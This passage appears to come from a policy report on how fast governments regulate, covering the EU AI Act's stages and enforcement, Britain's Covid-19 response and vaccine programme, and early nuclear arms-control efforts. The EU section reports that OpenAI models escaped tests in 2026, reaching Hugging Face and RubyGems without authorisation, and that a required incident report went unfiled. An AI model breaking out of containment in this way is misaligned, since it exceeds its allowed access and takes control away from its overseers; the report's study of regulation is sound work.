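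The FTC's remedies can also be slow. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2011, but the FTC did not announce a $5 billion penalty for violating it until 2019. The threat of such action can still change a company's behaviour early. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

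A president who took office in January 2029 could also use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to restore Biden's reporting requirement for AI companies within about three months, provided Congress had kept the relevant parts of the Act in force. The government would then know what the companies were training, but the requirement alone would not let it stop them.

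## European Union: the AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union already has the kind of law that Britain promised and Congress is still debating. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model, require its developer to reduce the risks, and fine the developer for refusing a request to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and by early December 2026 the Commission had used them only to ask for information.

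### Five years in stages

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. The table lists each stage of the Act with a leading AI model from that date. The last column gives rough values for METR's 50 per cent time horizon.

| Date | Stage | Months since last stage | Leading model | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
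| April 2021 | Proposal | | GPT-3 | seconds |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 32 | GPT-4 | a few minutes |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 to 20 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | 12 | o3 | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties | 12 | Claude Fable 5 | probably over 12 hours |

The final figure is a guess based on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Even so, the horizon grew more than a thousandfold while the EU wrote the law and brought it into force.

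The negotiations took 32 months, and the wait between the agreement and the enforcement powers was just as long. Much of that wait was deliberate, to give developers a year to prepare and then a second year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. In that second year, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials press developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. These talks remain the office's preferred tool.

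### The gap that ChatGPT exposed

The 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most other systems were subject to few requirements or none. This approach suits a program built for recruitment, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its developer could have avoided the strict requirements, while an employer that used the model to rank applicants would have been responsible for a system it could not inspect.

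OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. The Council had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021. Its common position, agreed six days after the release, would have extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI. But ChatGPT turned a technical point into the main dispute of the negotiations. Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, because they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral.

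The compromise sets two levels of obligation. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must also report serious incidents.

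The part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk took about a year to negotiate after ChatGPT appeared. The negotiation was quick partly because a bill was already under way, as with the British clause of October 2026.

### Whether the threshold picks out the right models

Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and about half the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Very few models exceeded it in December 2023.

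Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the AI Act's regulatory threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

The threshold still covers the frontier models, but it has become a poor guide to which other models matter. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, the leading models of August 2026 used roughly 40 to 70 times as much computation as those of December 2023, so a model just above the threshold is now far behind the frontier. Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, as they would the FRONTIER Act's. At the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch AI estimated, a developer in August 2026 could match a model from December 2023 with about a nineteenth of the computation, and so stay well below the threshold.

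These two problems call for opposite corrections. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models exist, which is a reason to lower the threshold or to test for dangerous abilities directly.

The threshold is only a presumption, so setting it at the wrong level does limited damage. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the line. A threshold that is too low therefore mostly wastes officials' time. Missing a dangerous small model would be worse, and the Commission can correct that error only if it has enough staff to notice it.

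### The tools for keeping up

Legislators expected the technology to change and gave the Commission several ways to adapt the rules. The quickest way to change the threshold is a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend details of a law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when the state of the art requires it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. This order of priorities seems wrong, because better criteria would help officials find dangerous models that took little computation to train.

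The code of practice details developers' duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

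Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can revise a law, but general wording leaves companies room to interpret it. One commitment in the EU code requires a developer to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a checklist for dividing that responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It appeared that October, more than a year after the duties began.

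The AI Office has more legal power than Britain's AI Security Institute but fewer experts. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. The British institute has more than 100 technical specialists. If 40 models passed the threshold, the EU unit would have less than one person for each. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the forecasts of superhuman AI research in 2027 are even roughly right, 2030 is much too late.

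A scientific panel of 60 independent experts is supposed to warn the office about dangers it has missed. By a simple majority, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to investigate a model and can lead it to put the model in the systemic-risk category (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year when it had no enforcement powers, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). This delay, which no legislature caused, left the Commission without the stopgap for ten of the twelve months it was meant to cover.

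### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only 22 days after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked more than 30 developers about security, external testing and monitoring after release.

By then the office had a more urgent problem, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages (Soares).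 The duty to report was already in force, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin reported in October (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The scientific panel contributed questions, and the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

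Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). So even with a law in force, it took about three months to get from a public warning to formal questions about it, and will take at least five to reach a formal case. The recall power could work faster in a worse emergency, but nobody has tried it.

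The cases may also fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that seems to mean planned trials, so an accidental escape may not count. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until a model's retirement. On that view, the incidents were failures of risk assessment, which the Act covers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation and its main concepts concern what companies sell.

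The Commission has the better argument about the Act's purpose, since a duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it began only after release. The exemption's wording, however, favours the companies. Even if the Commission wins, a developer could still use a model internally after withdrawing it from sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could instead require developers to restrict a model's internet access until they have fixed the safety problem. That would be more useful against the failures of 2026 than a recall would be.

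The office also depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked for the office to have enough staff and equipment to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The rules for models took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules at the core of the 2021 proposal. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun (Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the final dates.

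| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment or border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The case for delay was practical. Companies need technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements, and these standards were not ready. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission had first wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and by the new dates at the latest. National governments were also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025 (Gao).

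Opponents objected that people would have to wait longer for protection from systems that can cause them to lose a job or a visa. The delay also rewarded the governments that had missed their own deadline and penalised companies that had spent money to comply on time. Postponing the duties once makes the new deadline less believable. The practical case for delay is still somewhat stronger, because duties that nobody can define or enforce protect few people, but the EU had caused much of that problem itself.

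The postponement matters little for catastrophic risk because it does not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The omnibus is more useful as evidence of how fast the EU can legislate. It took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. Legislators also used it to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That date is within eleven months of the Commission opening an investigation into such images on the social network X in January. However, the ban was narrow and few politicians wanted to defend the practice, whereas a limit on frontier AI would be broader and meet more political opposition.

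### Too late or too early

The Act looks late because the first known autonomous intrusion came in the summer of 2026, days before the Commission could fine developers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an association of small technology companies calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

A faster negotiation would not have solved this. If the EU had settled the text by October 2022, before ChatGPT, the Act would probably have placed only weak duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the EU would then have needed to amend it. The Centre for Future Generations expected the Act to be difficult to amend. The omnibus suggests this was too pessimistic, although it is easier to agree on postponing duties than on adding them. The harmful delay came after December 2023. If the enforcement powers had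 started with the duties in August 2025, the Commission could have penalised OpenAI for the missing report in May, and might have had a functioning panel and a larger staff before the July break-in.

The think tank also noted that the law does not cover defence, labour market disruption or concentration of power. Its complaint that the Act was premature fits the high-risk rules well. Officials chose the high-risk categories before chatbots were widely used, and the rules will first apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

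It fits the rules for general-purpose models less well. Those rules cover loss of control and cyberattacks, the problems that arose in 2026. Their weakness comes from the 2021 draft, which treated AI as a product that becomes dangerous when someone sells or uses it. Under the Collingridge dilemma, early laws are prone to this sort of mistake, but if the EU had waited until 2026 to start legislating, the Commission would have had no powers that summer.

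Unless legislators repeal these powers, a Commission in office in December 2031 would inherit them and could send a developer a formal demand within weeks. A company that wanted European customers would have a strong reason to comply. If the danger came from a model a company kept for its own research, the Commission's power would depend on how broadly the research exemption applies, and the EU's courts could take years to decide that.

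## Covid-19: emergency action and the cost of delay

In March 2020, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after ministers introduced it, whereas the country still lacked its promised AI law after 29 months. The Covid-19 pandemic shows that democracies can act within days once people are dying in large numbers. But infections had been doubling every few days while ministers waited for clearer evidence, so the action came too late for many of those who died.

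### From the first alert to the first restrictions

On 31 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the notice the same day, so this is a reasonable date for the first international alert.

Chinese officials tried to keep the outbreak quiet. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about it on 30 December, and four days later police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. The national health authorities told laboratories not to publish findings without permission. The government did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. It locked down Wuhan three days later and built a 1,000-bed hospital there in about ten days. An autocracy can shut a city quickly, but this one had also punished people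 whose warnings could have made it act sooner.

| Place | Measure | Date | Days after the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Health checks on flights from Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | 0 |
| China | Lockdown of Wuhan | 23 January 2020 | 23 |
| United States | Ban on most foreign travellers from China | 2 February | 33 |
| South Korea | First commercial test authorised | 4 February | 35 |
| Italy | First towns locked down | 23 February | 54 |
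| Italy | National lockdown | 9 March | 69 |
| UK | Advice to avoid social contact | 16 March | 76 |
| UK | National lockdown | 23 March | 83 |
| India | National lockdown | 24 March | 84 |
| South Africa | National lockdown | 27 March | 87 |

The date of a lockdown is a poor measure of how late a country acted, because the virus did not arrive everywhere at once. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of confirmed cases at each lockdown: 7,375 in Italy, 927 in South Africa and 434 in India. By that measure India acted much earlier than Italy, though it gave people only about four hours' notice and stranded millions of migrant workers. Britain had reported 335 deaths when it locked down and Italy 366, so the two countries acted at about the same stage, but Britain had the advantage of watching Italian hospitals fill up for two weeks first.

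By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 each in Italy and the UK. Speed was only part of the reason. Taiwan is an island and could control its borders more easily. South Korea is a more useful comparison because it had a large outbreak in February and contained it with testing and contact tracing, without a national lockdown. Its officials had asked companies to develop tests when the country had four confirmed cases. Laws passed after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, allowed them to authorise the tests quickly and trace contacts through phone and bank card records. Taiwan had set up a command centre after SARS in 2003. Both are democracies, and Taiwan held a presidential election eleven days after the alert.

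Early action mostly gave these countries more time, and they still had to use it. Taiwan was slow to vaccinate its oldest residents, and more than 14,000 people died of Covid-19 there in 2022.

### What a week's delay costs

Early in an epidemic, cases grow by the same formula as METR's time horizon, multiplying by 2^(t/D) over t days, where D is the doubling time. The result depends heavily on D, and scientists disagreed about its value in March 2020. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. The Imperial College model that informed British policy used five days, according to *Epidemic interventions*, a later review of the modelling. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial modeller put the true figure for mid-March between 3.7 and 4.2 days.

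| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times |
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times |

A week's delay in mid-March multiplied infections by between three and five. A small error in estimating the doubling time also quickly leads to a large error in forecasting cases. Someone who assumed that cases doubled every five days would expect them to grow 18-fold in three weeks, but they would grow 128-fold if the true doubling time was three days.

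Governments were also working with old information. Pellis and colleagues estimated that an infection took at least nine days to show up in the case counts, because people had to fall ill, reach hospital and get a test result. After Britain asked people with symptoms to stay at home on 13 March, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for nine days and rose about eightfold. A government that tried a mild measure and waited to see whether it worked would therefore face a much larger epidemic by the time it found out.

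Cases also took far longer to fall than to rise. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, divided England's first wave into three periods. Confirmed cases grew by about 21 per cent a day at first and by 6 per cent after the voluntary measures, then fell by 4 per cent a day under lockdown. At those rates, one week of uncontrolled growth multiplies cases by 3.8 and takes about 33 days of lockdown to reverse. This fits the study's estimate that acting a week earlier would have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Ministers who delayed a lockdown because of its economic cost probably made it last longer.

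AI capabilities grow more slowly than an epidemic, but legislation is slow too. If METR's time horizon continued on its trend since 2023, it would double three times during even the fastest ordinary route to a British law. Covid cases doubled that many times in nine days. The comparison covers only how far a threat can grow before a rule takes effect, because a longer time horizon does no harm in itself.

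### The Inquiry's estimate and its critics

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, examined decisions by the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. Its *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, summed up their response as "too little, too late". Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" because all four governments knew that in the worst case up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus.

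By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. Three days later ministers advised people to avoid contact, and a week after that they ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. It adds that if restrictions had come sooner still, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

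The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021). Their model divides people by age and by whether they are susceptible, incubating the virus, infectious or recovered, with separate groups for care homes and for each stage of hospital treatment. The researchers fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in seven English regions, then ran it again with different lockdown dates.

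| First lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The model's range implies that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Extending the lockdown by two weeks at the end would have prevented only about 8,300 by December, so an extra day of lockdown would have prevented far more deaths at the beginning than at the end. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

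Britain's statistics regulator criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modelling had "established" this number (Office for Statistics Regulation, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, letter of February 2026). The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 is an estimate of their combined effect. The Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive but that the finding rested on all the evidence (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

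Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, made a more fundamental criticism. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full lockdown. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, then rebuilt the Imperial model and questioned its conclusion that only full lockdowns brought infections down. In The Spectator, Wood called the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable".

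Wood's result is hard to confirm, because the time from infection to death varies a lot between people and a small error in estimating it would move the peak by several days. Arnold and colleagues fall between the two positions. They estimate that cases were still rising after the voluntary measures, but much more slowly, and that more than half of the total slowdown came before the lockdown took effect. Even if Wood is right, there is still a case for acting earlier, because advice that was enough to turn the epidemic around in mid-March would also have saved lives a week earlier, when there were fewer infections. His criticism is mainly about whether the government needed to use compulsion.

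Other critics doubt that timing mattered much. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and a study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. The average covers countries that acted at very different stages, so it is weak evidence of what a week's delay does during rapid growth. The study of earlier lockdowns is a more direct challenge, but governments often locked down early because their outbreaks were already bad, which would hide a benefit of acting early when countries are compared.

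Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method than Imperial's and estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June. They cite two other UK studies, with estimates of 28,000 and 30,000. All of these estimates assume that earlier measures would have worked as well as the real ones did, though people might have been less willing to stay at home before they had seen the death toll rise. The exact number is uncertain, but it seems much more likely that the delay caused thousands of deaths than that it caused none.

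### The Coronavirus Act

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The Commons passed it in one day, on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March, 85 days after the first alert. Government lawyers could write such a long bill quickly because they already had a draft law for an influenza pandemic, prepared after an exercise in 2016. The Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work, moved court hearings online and supported the scheme that paid the wages of people who could not work.

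But ministers did not use it for the lockdown. The health secretary relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which allowed him to make regulations without asking Parliament first. The regulations took effect on 26 March, three days after Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the lockdown. MPs did not vote on them until 4 May.

This is the strongest evidence so far that existing laws determine how fast a new government can act. British ministers have no comparable Act for AI.

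Acting so fast caused problems. The Inquiry found that people confused advice with law, which undermined trust and sometimes made the rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. It wants time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. The Coronavirus Act had some of these safeguards, since most of its temporary powers expired after two years and MPs could vote every six months to end them. Restrictions can still last too long. According to the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), that country's inquiry found that some stayed in place longer than necessary and against public health advice.

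### Vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, apparently without official permission, and the authorities closed their laboratory the next day. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days after publication and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. Russia approved a vaccine in August, before any large trial, although the Inquiry calls Britain the first country in the world to approve one. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

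The US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020. Companies normally finish a small safety trial before paying for a larger one, and build up large-scale production only when they are fairly confident of approval. This limits their losses, because most candidate vaccines fail. Under Warp Speed, companies prepared large trials while the small ones were still running and manufactured doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed results as they came in. Each large trial still enrolled tens of thousands of people, so the extra risk was mainly financial, and the government took on most of it.

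It did so partly by buying in advance. In July 2020 it guaranteed Pfizer a customer by agreeing to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. It paid Moderna for development as well as for doses. It also used the Defense Production Act, the law President Biden later applied to AI, to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies.

The programme backed six main candidates based on three technologies. If each had a one-in-three chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one worked would be

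1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%

The one-in-three chance is only an illustration, and vaccines based on the same technology might well fail together, but this is why it made sense for the government to pay for doses it might have to throw away. American regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020 and never authorised AstraZeneca's. The programme had cost roughly $18 billion by then. Covid was killing more than 20,000 Americans a week in January 2021, so the programme was cheap if it brought vaccination forward by even a few weeks.

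The 326 days, however, leave out most of the scientific work. Researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades, and had learned how to stabilise the coronavirus's spike protein while studying MERS. Distribution was much slower than development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million.

A government could still apply the method to AI regulation. The ordinary British timetable of 13 to 38 months assumes that guidance and hiring start after a bill has passed. If both ran alongside the bill, the total would fall to 10 to 26 months. Ministers would need an exception to the rule against spending money on a new function before Parliament approves it. They would waste some money if the bill failed, but that risk would be small compared with Warp Speed's.

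### Preparations before 2020

Britain had plans, advisers and stockpiles. *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England* reports that the country's emergency committees and scientific advisory groups met before the end of January 2020. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States first and Britain second for health security. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared made the early failures worse.

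The plans were mainly for influenza. They assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so they included little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing. The stockpile contained masks and gloves but no surgical gowns, although in 2019 an advisory group had recommended adding them. The United States had handed out most of its respirator masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had never properly replaced them.

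Both governments had also rehearsed for a pandemic. Britain's Cygnus exercise in October 2016 simulated severe influenza and showed that the country could not cope with the demand for care. America's Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019 exposed confusion over who was in charge. *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026) describes the Inquiry's report on social care, which found that officials had not finished carrying out Cygnus's recommendations for the sector when the virus arrived. Until mid-April 2020, no policy required hospitals to test or isolate patients before discharging them to care homes. By July 2022, more than 43,000 care home residents had died with Covid. The three years between Cygnus and the pandemic gave officials enough time to carry out the recommendations, but nobody made them finish.

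Scientific advice was also slow. The Imperial modeller told the Inquiry that his group published an estimate of the infection fatality rate on 11 February, but the government's modelling committee did not include one in its consensus until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. Checking results is usually sensible, but here it took almost three weeks, in an epidemic that can double in less than one. Governments that wait for experts to agree about AI could make the same mistake.

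### Preparing for the next pandemic

Governments have moved much more slowly since the emergency ended. The Inquiry published its 19 recommendations in November 2025, and the UK Government (2026) responded 125 days later, in March 2026. In 2020, the government went from the first alert to a lockdown in 83 days. The Inquiry's final report is due by summer 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began. New Zealand accepted all 63 of its inquiry's recommendations in some form, but only 21 in full, and chose to review its Health Act instead of passing a separate pandemic law.

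In 2021 the G7 countries adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, less than a third of the time it took in 2020. But in August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Voters may give governments little credit for preventing a disaster, which makes such programmes easy to cut.

The main international response is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that the WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025 after three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Countries cannot sign it yet because they must first adopt an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products made from them, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the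 Americas.

The annex is a bargain between countries. Those that find a new virus would share samples and genetic data quickly, and manufacturers that use them would set aside part of their vaccines and medicines for the WHO to distribute. Negotiators were supposed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026 but asked for more time (Health Policy Watch, *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). In September, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both halves of the bargain in the November talks (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic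 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

Even if negotiators meet that target, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the first alert from Wuhan. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, and the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is unlikely to ratify it.

Another reform took effect much sooner. In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks, to add a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The amendments came into force in September 2025, about fifteen months later. Such amendments bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a new treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States rejected the changes but could not delay them for other members.

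## Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer: two international agreements after a warning

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, came into force almost 25 years after scientists on the American bomb project warned that other countries would soon have bombs too. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took fourteen and a half years from warning to entry into force. No single government could have removed either danger, and the same may be true of frontier AI.

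| Step | Nuclear weapons | Years after warning | Ozone layer | Years after warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists' warning | June 1945 | | June 1974 | |
| US law in operation | January 1947 | 1.6 | October 1978 | 4.3 |
| Treaty open for signature | July 1968 | 23.1 | September 1987 | 13.2 |
| Treaty in force | March 1970 | 24.7 | January 1989 | 14.5 |

### The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

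Five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent the US government a warning now known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long, and that unless countries agreed on international control, an arms race would start as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. They guessed that a rival might need three or four years to overcome the head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the report. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for that test.

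Congress acted quickly at home. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a civilian commission took over the bomb project the following January. This was easier because the government already owned nearly the whole industry. The Act also restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. But it did little about the danger the scientists had described, and it was no substitute for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

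### The Baruch Plan

Truman's envoy Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal for such an agreement to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear operation, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

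The order of these steps was a serious problem because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. American scientists would also have kept their knowledge of how to build more. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and by 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock.

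*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and several discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

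A fairer offer might have failed too, because Joseph Stalin would probably have preferred a bomb of his own to anything the United States could offer. He had given the Soviet bomb project top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the commission's vote.

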